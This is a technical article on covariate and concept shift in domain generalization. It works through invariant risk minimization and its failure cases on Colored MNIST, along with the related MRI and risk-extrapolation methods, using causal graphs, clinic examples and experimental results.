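# Covariate shift and concept shift: what penalties across training environments assume

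## What can change between environments

Supervised learning fits a model that predicts a label Y from inputs X, such as a diagnosis from a scan. Its standard theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a wildlife survey moves to another country, and a model that did well in training can start to make mistakes. Domain generalization aims to prevent such failures when no data from the new setting are available. Its methods train on several environments (or domains), which are data sources that each have their own joint distribution of X and Y, and use the differences between them to predict how new environments might differ.

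*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can classify its training images by landscape and then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the background is green in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green is strong, but it varies between the countries, which is a reason to distrust it. Shuffling the two collections together loses the information about this variation.

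The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ scores a prediction against the label. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) ignores where each example came from and minimizes the average loss on the pooled data, so an environment with more examples counts for more. The methods at issue here add a second term:

average of R_e(f) over the training environments + λ × (disagreement between environments).

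The penalty weight λ sets how much average accuracy to give up for agreement between environments. The penalty can measure disagreement as the variance of the risks, a distance between gradients, or some property of the features inside the model. With any of these measures, forcing agreement in training helps only if the same agreement goes with low risk in the new environment. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that no method can generalize to arbitrary test environments, so every method assumes something about which ones might turn up.

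### Covariate, concept and label shift

One can factor a joint distribution in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The common types of shift differ in which factor moves. Some imaginary clinics that predict flu show how.

Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between environments while P(Y|X) stays the same. Let X record whether a patient has had recent contact with a flu case, and let Y record whether the patient has flu. At clinic A, 50% of patients have had contact, and at clinic B, 80% have. At both clinics, 40% of patients with contact and 10% of patients without contact have flu, so the correct prediction for a patient with a given X is the same at A and B. But the overall flu rate is 25% at A and 34% at B, and the share of flu patients who report contact is 80% at A and 94% at B, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) both differ between the clinics.

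Concept shift means that P(Y|X) differs between environments. Clinic C has the same half-and-half mix as clinic A, but most people in its region have had a vaccine, and only 20% of the patients with contact have flu. A rule learned at A predicts twice the true risk for those patients.

Under label shift, P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same. Let X now record whether the patient coughs, and suppose that everywhere 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. Where 10% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08/0.26, or 31%. Where half of patients have flu, the probability is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X), as it does here, and then it counts as concept shift too. Not all authors use the term this way. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, groups label shift with covariate shift among the changes that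 reweighting or alignment can partly repair, and reserves "concept shift" for a harder case.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, put the two main types on one scale. Let t say which of two environments an example comes from. The mutual information between t and the data, in bits, measures how far the joint distributions differ, and the chain rule splits it:

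I(X, Y; t) = I(X; t) + I(Y; t | X).

The first term on the right is the covariate shift and the second is the concept shift. For the two coughing clinics, weighted equally, the total is 0.147 bits, of which 0.045 bits are covariate shift and 0.102 bits are concept shift. For clinics A and B, the concept shift is zero.

The concept-shift term also puts a lower bound on error. Federici and colleagues measure a model's error in each environment by the divergence between the true P(Y|X) and the model's version of it. They prove that the training and test errors add up to at least I(Y; t | X)/(1 − α), where α is the smaller environment's share of the data. With equal shares, this bound is twice the concept shift, so no predictor that uses only coughs can match the true P(Y|X) at both clinics. Covariate shift imposes no such bound, but it can still cause errors. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues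 (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that fitting a model to finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs are dense and badly where the new inputs lie.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learner, since nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It concludes that any remedy must include later training that gives the model information about the change, possibly through new labelled examples. That seems right for arbitrary changes, but domain generalization depends on the changes being restricted in some way, and the restriction need not match a textbook type of shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together, with effects that a remedy for either one alone cannot address.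 *Moment Alignment* (2025) adds that real shifts rarely fit the pure definitions, and that meeting those definitions is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary.

### Three causal graphs

Whether P(Y|X) changes between environments depends on the process that generates the data. A causal graph represents this process with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Three small graphs recur throughout the literature.

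In the simplest case, the inputs cause the label, as contact causes flu. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. So if P(X) changes, we have no reason to expect P(Y|X) to change too, and a change in P(X) alone is covariate shift. In their example, gene splicing, the basic machinery may be stable across species even though the genomes it processes differ.

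In an anticausal graph, the label causes some of the inputs, as flu causes coughing. P(X|Y) is stable, and P(Y|X) changes whenever P(Y) does. Schölkopf and colleagues put handwriting recognition in this class because the writer's intention to produce a 7 causes the image of a 7. In the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one speaker argues that the pixels cause the label, because a human annotator looks at the finished pixels and then names the digit. Both readings are defensible, since the first takes Y to be the writer's intention and the second takes it to be the annotator's answer. An X-ray labeled with a biopsy result is a clearer anticausal case.

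The remaining graph has a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the label. Damp, crowded housing might cause coughs and spread flu. Coughing would then predict flu even among patients whose cough was not caused by flu, and repairing the houses would weaken the link. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, observe that confounded problems share some features with anticausal ones.

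Both of the latter graphs allow P(Y|X) to change while the label mechanism, the process that produces the label from its direct causes, stays the same. For example, in the clinic where 10% of patients have flu, a new drug might suppress flu coughs so that 40% of flu patients cough instead of 80%. People catch flu just as before, but the probability that a coughing patient has flu falls from 31% to 18%. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish two assumptions. Their "fixed relationship assumption" holds P(Y|X) constant, while their "fixed mechanism assumption" holds only the label mechanism constant and allows different interventions on the inputs in different environments, which can cause covariate shift, concept shift or both. Arjovsky and colleagues use a slightly looser form of the fixed mechanism assumption, in which the expected label given its direct causes must stay the same but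 the amount of noise around it may vary within a finite range.

We can't tell the type of shift from a graph without knowing which arrows change. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers inputs that include both causes C and effects E of the label Y, and shows that P(Y | C, E) depends only on P(Y | C) and P(E | Y). If both are stable, covariate shift holds for the full set of inputs, even though some of them are effects of the label. In the coughing example, suppose flu had become more common only because more patients had contact with it. A clinic that recorded both contact and coughs would then face covariate shift, while a clinic that recorded only coughs would face concept shift.

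### Colored MNIST and the choice of features

This dependence on what one records is easiest to see in Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset widely used to test methods in this literature. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, as follows.

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 a provisional label of 0 and the digits 5 to 9 a provisional label of 1.
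2. They flipped each label with probability 25%. Even a perfect reader of digits can therefore be right only three times in four.
3. They coloured each image red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour at a rate that depends on the environment. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

The shape of the digit causes the label and the label causes the colour. The label mechanism, shape plus a 25% chance of a flip, is identical everywhere, and only the arrow from label to colour changes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the label is 1, taking the two classes as equally common:

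| What the predictor uses | Training, 90% agreement | Training, 80% agreement | Test, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only: a digit from 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only: red | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Both: a digit from 5 to 9, in red | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| Both: a digit from 5 to 9, in green | 25% | 43% | 96% |

P(Y | shape) is the same in all three environments, but P(Y | colour) and P(Y | shape, colour) are not. Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends on which features X contains. There is no concept shift for a predictor that uses only shape, but a lot for one that uses the whole image.

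The bottom row also shows why ERM fails here. In both training environments, a green digit from 5 to 9 is more likely to have label 0 than label 1, so the best rule for the pooled data uses colour whenever colour and shape conflict. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network with ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. The same kind of network, trained on greyscale images, reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

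Federici and colleagues describe the general pattern for a pair of features like these. Concept shift is zero given the stable feature alone, can be positive given both features, and is at least as large given the unstable feature alone as it is given both. Discarding a feature can therefore reduce concept shift or increase it, depending on which feature is discarded.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that there is some representation Φ of the inputs for which P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every environment. Covariate shift is the special case in which Φ can be the whole input. In the original Colored MNIST, Φ has to exclude colour.

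They also built a version of the dataset in which a model need not ignore colour. The labels have no noise, so every digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1. Each image gets a random colour, and a selection step then decides whether to keep it. In the first training environment, the step keeps an image with probability 90% if its colour matches its label and 10% if it doesn't. The other environments use 80% and 20%, then 10% and 90%. Colour again agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, so P(Y | colour) changes exactly as before. But shape now determines the label, so colour adds no further information. P(Y | shape, colour) is stable, and only the frequency of each combination of shape and colour changes.

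The two versions look alike if you check only the correlation between colour and label, but ERM behaves very differently on them. On the selected version, its test error was 47% when trained on 1,000 examples and 8% when trained on 60,000. On the original version, the error was 78% with 1,000 examples and still 72% with 60,000. More data greatly reduced the error under covariate shift but only slightly under concept shift. As the 47% error shows, a model can still do badly when P(Y|X) is stable if it has seen few examples of the rare combinations.

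The noiseless labels matter a good deal in this construction. Let p be the probability that a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1, and ψ the probability of keeping a pair that does not match. For such a digit in the colour that does not match, the formula of Ahuja and colleagues comes to

P(Y = 1 | X) = pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)(1 − ψ)).

They describe this as relatively stable when p is high, but p has to be very high. With p = 0.99, the probability runs from 92% in the first training environment to 99.9% in the test environment, and with p = 0.95 it runs from 68% to 99%. With p = 0.75, it is 25%, 43% and 96%, as in the bottom row of the table. Selection on noisy labels thus produces the same distribution as colouring by the label, so we can't tell which process occurred from shape, colour and label alone, however much data we have. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* similarly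 notes that covariate shift can come from several distinct causal scenarios.

In a further variant from Ahuja and colleagues, with a hidden confounder, colour depends on whether the label was flipped and not on the label itself. The label mechanism is again the same in every environment, but P(Y|X) still changes. For a digit from 5 to 9 in one of the two colours, it takes the same values as before, 25%, 43% and 96%.

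### Inputs that only one environment contains

Two environments often do not contain the same inputs, although every comparison so far has assumed that they do. Ahuja and colleagues mention photographs of birds in one environment and sketches of birds in another. The support of an environment is the set of values that X can take there. In the space of raw pixels, the supports of these two environments may not overlap at all.

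Two environments' P(Y|X) cannot be compared on inputs that occur in only one of them, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves. Suppose a region of inputs has probability zero in the first environment and positive probability in the second. The first environment's P(Y|X) can be set to any value in that region without changing the probability of any event in that environment. The difference between the two environments' P(Y|X), averaged over the second environment's inputs, can therefore take almost any value. Saying that photographs and sketches share one P(Y|X) relies on an assumption about how the rule for photographs would extend to sketches, and no number of photographs can test that assumption.

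Arjovsky and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by either mapping the inputs to features whose supports overlap or assuming a rule, such as a linear one, that is simple enough to carry over into regions without data. Chen and Xia instead redefine concept shift by comparing nearby inputs rather than identical ones.

They find the pairs by optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move the probability of one distribution onto another when the cost is the distance moved. The solution is a joint distribution γ* over pairs (x, x′), with x from the first environment and x′ from the second, and it puts most of its weight on pairs that lie close together. A small entropy term, with weight β, makes the solution unique. The minimum cost is their measure of covariate shift. Their measure of concept shift is

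E over pairs (x, x′) from γ* of W₁(P₁(Y|x), P₂(Y|x′)),

where W₁ is the transport distance between two label distributions. For a label that is 0 or 1, W₁ is just the difference in the probability of a 1.

Suppose the inputs are 0 and 10 in one environment and 1 and 11 in the other, all equally likely within their environment. With β close to zero, transport pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. Suppose also that the probability of label 1 is 20% at 0, 30% at 1, and 70% at both 10 and 11. The probabilities differ by 10 percentage points in the first pair and 0 in the second, so the concept shift is the average, 5 percentage points. The older definition gives no value for this example. When the two input distributions are identical and β is zero, each input pairs with itself, and Chen and Xia recover the older definition exactly if the labels are deterministic.

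With this repair, the measure of concept shift can be above zero even when the environments share one label rule. Clinics A and B share a rule, but 50% of A's patients have had contact and 80% of B's. Transport has to pair 30% of the patients at A, who have not had contact, with patients at B who have. Flu probabilities differ by 30 points within these pairs, so concept shift is 9 points under the new measure and zero under the strict definition. The new measure includes any difference in labels between paired inputs, even one that a shared rule produces because the inputs differ. Where the supports do not overlap, the data cannot distinguish such differences from a change in the rule, so a measure that combines the two was probably unavoidable.

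What Chen and Xia gain is a bound on test error that they can estimate from samples:

test error ≤ training error + L_h L′ × (covariate shift) + L × (concept shift).

Here L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the prediction and with the label. A smoother model, with a smaller L_h, shrinks the covariate term but does not change the concept term. In experiments, the estimated bound followed the test error closely on Colored MNIST. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images of objects in different visual styles, the bound was much looser but moved in the same direction as the test error.

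Label noise complicates the estimate because the estimator has only one label at each input, so it compares single labels rather than distributions. If two identical environments each had 25% of their labels flipped at random, paired labels would disagree 37.5% of the time, giving an apparent concept shift of 0.375 when the true value is zero. Chen and Xia prove that this bias cannot exceed the sum of the square roots of the two environments' irreducible errors (the squared error of the best possible predictor), but this bound allows a large bias when labels are as noisy as those of Colored MNIST. Like the older definitions, the measure also depends on the choice of features. For both image datasets, Chen and Xia computed it on the features inside the network and had to recompute it at each checkpoint, because training changes those features and therefore the measured shift.

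## Invariant risk minimization and the assumption of a stable label rule

Since concept shift depends on the choice of features, a training method can search for features that remove it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features that have the same label rule in every training environment, though the environments may differ in every other way.

### Why fix only the label rule

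A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the case for assuming so little. An input X₁ causes the label, and the label causes a second input X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), and regressing Y on both inputs gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), so these two coefficients change with the environment.

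ERM on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 15/16 and has a squared error below 1, while using X₁ alone gives an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. But if X₂ is measured with a noise variance of 100 in a new environment where σ² = 10, the pooled rule's error rises to about 88, while the X₁ rule's error is 10.

The coefficient on X₁ is the only useful quantity that stays fixed. The spread of X₁, the spread of Y and the noise around the rule all double from one training environment to the other, so a method that required any of them to match would reject the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection to two older approaches. Methods that match the distribution of features across environments reject X₁ because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution everywhere, rejects X₁ because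 the noise changes. Minimizing the worst training risk also fails, because it amounts to ERM with the environments reweighted, and every reweighting gives X₂ a large coefficient.

Lopez-Paz (2026), a co-author of IRM, makes the philosophical argument in *Against All Likelihood* that we should judge a statement by whether it stays true as circumstances change, not by its probability under one distribution. The essay draws on the physicist Eugene Wigner's distinction between laws of nature and initial conditions. A body, for example, falls the same way whatever the light or temperature around it. P(X) resembles the initial conditions, and the label rule resembles the law. A model of the true process, like the one based on X₁ above, may also fit the training data worse than a model that uses spurious correlations.

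A theorem from Ahuja and colleagues turns this into a guarantee for squared error. It assumes that, given some features Φ*(X), the label has the same mean and variance in every possible environment. It also assumes that in at least one of these environments, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In that environment, no predictor can have an error below the irreducible noise. The predictor E[Y | Φ*(X)] has an error equal to that noise in every environment, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. In Colored MNIST, the environment with no extra information would be one with randomly coloured digits. The guarantee covers only the worst case, and ERM will usually do better if new environments resemble the training ones.

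### The IRM problem and IRMv1

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns inputs into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into predictions. The problem is to

minimize the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier on given features depends only on the mean of the label given those features. One classifier can therefore be best everywhere only if

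E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for any two training environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove that the two conditions are equivalent. P(X) matters to this condition only by determining which feature values occur, and the variance of Y around its mean does not matter at all. X₁ passes in the regression example even though its risk is twice as high in one environment as in the other.

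For a binary label, however, the mean is the probability that the label is 1, which also determines the noise. Suppose a version of Colored MNIST flipped 25% of the labels in one environment and 10% in another. A digit from 5 to 9 would then have label 1 with probability 75% in the first and 90% in the second, so IRM would reject shape as a feature. IRM therefore allows additive noise to vary across environments, but not the rate of labelling errors.

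The constraint is hard to use in practice because it contains a separate minimization for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first restrict w to linear classifiers. Penalizing the distance between w and each environment's best linear classifier turns out to work badly. As the representation shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the penalty jumps exactly at the solution they want. They instead penalize the slope of the risk at w, which changes smoothly. And since rescaling Φ can make up for any rescaling of w, they fix w at the number 1 and let Φ be the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

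minimize the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ × [dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]².

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would lower the risk in environment e. For squared error, it equals 2E_e[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)]. If Φ(X) is the true conditional mean of the label, the errors average to zero at each value of Φ(X), so the derivative is zero for any P(X) and any amount of noise around the mean. The converse does not hold, because errors at different values of Φ(X) can cancel.

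For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across sufficiently varied training environments extends to all environments. The number of training environments required grows with the number of inputs d, and is about 2d for a one-dimensional representation. They have no such theorem for nonlinear models, but two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment. The best possible invariant predictor gets 75% in both. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRMv1 settings behind this result were chosen partly by their performance in the test environment, an advantage that ERM did not have.

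### Covariate shift leaves IRM nothing to remove

Under pure covariate shift, the label rule for the full input is the same in every environment. The best predictor for the pooled data, E[Y|X], is therefore also the best predictor in each environment. It satisfies IRM's constraint, and its IRMv1 penalty is zero for any λ. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM already returns this predictor, so adding the constraint does not change the solution.

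The constraint can do harm even here if the model is too simple. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X has a bell-shaped distribution around zero whose variance differs between environments. The only invariant linear rule predicts zero for every input, although X determines Y exactly. A pooled fit with an intercept would at least predict the average label.

Ahuja and colleagues asked whether the two methods also need similar amounts of data. They analysed a version of IRM that minimizes the average risk among predictors whose average squared IRMv1 derivative is at most ε. Their main results are for squared error and a finite set of |H| candidate predictors, with the loss bounded by L and its derivative with respect to w by L′. For covariate shift, they also assume that every environment covers the whole input space and that E[Y|X] is one of the candidates. To get within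 ν of the lowest possible risk with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

for ERM: (8L²/ν²) log(2|H|/δ) examples;
for IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) examples.

With many candidates, the term containing |H| dominates the IRM bound, and this term differs from the ERM bound only by having a 4 instead of a 2. For a million candidates and δ = 5%, the IRM bound is about 4% larger. Both bounds are upper limits on the data each method needs, so they don't prove that the methods learn equally fast, but they give no reason to expect an advantage from IRM.

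The results differ when P(Y|X) changes. Here the theory assumes that Y is a linear function of some hidden variables Z₁ plus independent noise. The inputs are a linear mixture of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, which may be effects of the label or share a hidden confounder with it. ERM goes on using Z₂ even with infinite data. IRM gets within a squared distance ε of the ideal coefficients once it has

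(16L′⁴/ε²) log(2|H|/δ) examples,

so halving ε takes four times as much data. If the label depends on Z₁ through a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments must grow like nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs. Few real collections of data have that many sources.

The theorem also excludes candidates that are too close to zero. The predictor that outputs zero for every input always satisfies the IRMv1 constraint, so the theorem rules out by assumption a solution that training can reach.

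### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on the original Colored MNIST, the selected and confounded variants, and a hybrid in which colour follows the label 80% of the time and the label flip the other 20%. They chose λ by validation on only the training environments. The table gives the test error in percent for different numbers of training examples.

| Variant | ERM, 1,000 | IRM, 1,000 | ERM, 10,000 | IRM, 10,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
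|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (covariate shift) | 47.3 | 42.8 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Confounded | 65.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Original (anticausal) | 78.0 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 | 67.0 | 62.1 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

On the selected variant, neither method consistently does better. On the other three, IRM does much better than ERM with 60,000 examples but has no real advantage with 1,000. The error of 32.8% on the original version means 67.2% accuracy, so IRM's earlier success there did not depend on using the test environment to choose settings.

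In the confounded variant, IRM's error of about 45% is far below ERM's 68%, but only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that identified shapes perfectly would be wrong only 25% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounding may take more data to overcome. One possible reason is that colour in this variant shows whether the label was flipped, so it provides almost no information about the label until the network combines it with shape.

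They also ran regressions with ten-dimensional inputs and measured the squared distance between the estimated and ideal coefficients. With a hidden confounder and 50 examples, the distance was 0.59 for IRM and 1.48 for ERM. With 2,000 examples it was 0.07 for both, because the confounder in this set-up biased ERM only slightly. Whether IRM is worthwhile therefore depends on how large the bias is, not just on whether there is a confounder.

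Newer experiments on text favour IRM more clearly. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, using book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created spurious features in three ways: from the label, from a hidden confounder and by selection. In the label-based version, an inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

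IRM's gains here include selection, where Ahuja and colleagues found none. The difference probably comes from how well the stable features determine the label. Shape determines it completely in the selected Colored MNIST, whereas a linear classifier on fixed text features leaves much uncertainty. Selection on uncertain labels changes P(Y|X). These tests still favour IRM, because the training environments are designed to vary the spurious feature and the test environment reverses it completely. Grunenwald and colleagues, in their survey of earlier language research, report limited benefits when the environments were naturally occurring genres.

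### A case where IRMv1 does worse than ERM

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1. X₁, which stands for shape, disagrees with Y with probability α in every environment, and X₂, which stands for colour, disagrees with probability β_e. They set α to 0.1 and train on β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, so shape is the better clue as well as the stable one. The test environment has β = 0.9. These are the average losses, each half the squared error, with unlimited data:

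| Method | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 becomes the scalar version as λ grows without limit. The scalar version gives colour a weight of 0.33, more than ERM's 0.25.

Léon Bottou, a co-author of IRM, worked out why. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e be the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The IRMv1 derivative is zero in environment e when

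w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab_e = w₁a + w₂b_e.

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. Either w₂ is zero, as intended, or w₁ = 1/(2a). In the latter case, the terms containing b_e cancel for every possible b_e, so adding training environments cannot rule the solution out. The weight on colour is then

w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)),

which is a real number other than zero only if a² is greater than 1/2. For α below one half, that means α below about 0.146. The failure thus occurs when the stable feature is reliable, and the original Colored MNIST, with its 25% label noise, lies outside the range.

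When shape and colour both point to label 1, this predictor outputs 0.96, but the true mean of the label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When shape points to 1 and colour to −1, it outputs 0.29, but the true means are 0.38 and 0.50. Its outputs are too far from zero when shape and colour agree and too close to zero when they conflict, and these errors cancel in the single number that IRMv1 checks. Exact IRM would reject this predictor because the mean label at each output value differs between the environments.

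The harm is in the confidence of the predictions. ERM, exact IRM and the scalar version all predict the same class for every input here, so they have the same accuracy. In experiments with neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when Kamath and colleagues gave the network separate branches for shape and colour and made colour the stable feature.

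One remedy for linear models is to check more than one number per environment. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes environment invariant linear least squares, which does this. The method also assumes only that the mean label given the right inputs is stable, but it penalizes correlation between the errors and each selected input. In the two-bit example, no predictor that uses colour could pass this check in both training environments. But the method selects among measured variables, so it does not carry over directly to pixels.

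Exact IRM can also fail. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which each of two inputs, used alone, has a stable label rule, but the distribution of one input varies. That input predicts the label better in the training environments, so IRM chooses it. In other environments it is almost always zero and carries almost no information about the label, and the worst-case loss of IRM's predictor is no better than that of predicting zero everywhere. A feature with a stable label rule may thus become useless if the input distribution changes enough, and IRM does not account for this.

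Sampling error is another difficulty. In a two-bit example with three training environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the rates α and β_e by at most half a percentage point, about as much as they might vary in a finite sample. When the scalar constraint was enforced exactly, the solution became to always predict zero. IRMv1 with a moderate λ was hardly affected, but the best λ depends on the amount of data, and there is no known principled way to choose it.

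### Holding the prediction fixed given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, argue that IRMv1 fails because it never compares environments directly. For squared error, its condition is E_e[f(X)Y] = E_e[f(X)²] in each environment. The right-hand side depends on P(X), which can differ between environments, so the condition can hold in every environment without either side being equal across them.

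Their alternative, called MRI because it mirrors IRM, reverses IRM's conditioning by requiring the mean prediction given the label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E_e[f(X)Y] be the same. In the two-bit example this quantity is w₁a + w₂b_e, so two environments with different b_e can have the same value only if w₂ is zero. Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear models in general, MRI-v1 removes all the spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments vary enough.

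In their experiments, the results depended heavily on how they enforced the constraints. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the zero predictor, and its test accuracy on the original Colored MNIST was 23%, against 63% for MRI-v1. With an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training, IRMv1 reached 66% and MRI-v1 65%. On a version with 10% label noise, the same procedure gave an accuracy of 91% for IRMv1 and 90% for MRI-v1, but IRMv1 had a test cross-entropy of 0.47, against 0.29 for MRI-v1. As in the two-bit example, IRMv1 still relied somewhat on colour, which was not visible in its accuracy.

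Each condition suits a different causal direction. IRM's condition is right when the features cause the label. Clinics A and B have the same flu rate given contact, so IRM would keep contact as a feature. The exact MRI condition would exclude it, because the share of flu patients with contact differs between the clinics. Excluding contact would do harm under a shift that ERM handles without any penalty.

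Coughing is an effect of flu, and it gives the opposite result when only the flu rate changes. The exact MRI condition would keep coughing as a feature, while IRM would reject it because the probability of flu given a cough changes. However, Huh and Baidya's assumptions exclude this case. They require both P(Y) and the distribution of the invariant features to be constant, partly because E_e[f(X)Y] can change with the frequency of each label even when E[f(X) | Y] does not.

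When both distributions are constant, the right features can satisfy either condition, and the causal direction no longer matters. Colored MNIST is one such case. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features given the label could also solve it, but would fail if the mix of digits changed. The film-plot task of Grunenwald and colleagues is another case. They treat genre as a cause of the text and attribute IRM's success on this task to keeping the two genres equally common in every environment.

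## Risk-variance penalties and the assumption of equal difficulty

IRM does not protect against changes in P(X) alone. To protect against both covariate shift and concept shift, Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed requiring a model to have the same risk in every training environment. They argue that more equal risks make a model less sensitive to either shift and to both together. This argument holds only if the environments are equally difficult, meaning that the predictor we want would have the same risk in each.

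### Extrapolating from the training risks

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the highest risk among the training environments. This also protects against any mixture of those environments, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks. Krueger and colleagues let some of the weights be negative, as long as all of them add up to 1. Their minimax method, MM-REx, minimizes

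max of Σ a_e R_e(f), over weights with Σ a_e = 1 and every a_e ≥ a_min,

which equals

(1 − m·a_min) × (highest risk) + a_min × (sum of all risks)

for m environments. Setting a_min to zero gives group DRO. With a negative a_min, the worst environment gets a weight above 1 and all the others get negative weights.

In Colored MNIST, the environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the label (90% and 80% in training, 10% in the test). Since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, the test distribution is exactly eight times the second training distribution minus seven times the first, and every model's test risk is 8R₂ − 7R₁. A model that uses only colour has training errors of 10% and 20%, so its test error is 90%. A model with equal training risks has the same risk in the test environment, even though 10% agreement is far outside the training range. Group DRO covers only agreement rates between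 80% and 90%, and its test accuracy was 22.3%, against 66.1% for MM-REx.

Extrapolation can also produce environments that cannot exist. With weights of 10 and −9, for example, colour would agree with the label −10% of the time. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method may include such distributions, and they leave open how this affects training.

As a_min falls towards minus infinity, MM-REx comes to demand exactly equal risks. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) has the same limit but is easier to train. It minimizes

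average of R_e(f) + λ × Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

The original formula sums the risks instead of averaging them, which only rescales λ. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from the minimax problem. That is true in general, but V-REx is close to MM-REx when there are only two environments, because MM-REx then penalizes the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx penalizes its square. V-REx reached 68.7% on Colored MNIST, slightly above IRMv1's 66.9%, using the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRMv1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies the same kind of extrapolation to the IRM penalty instead of the risk.

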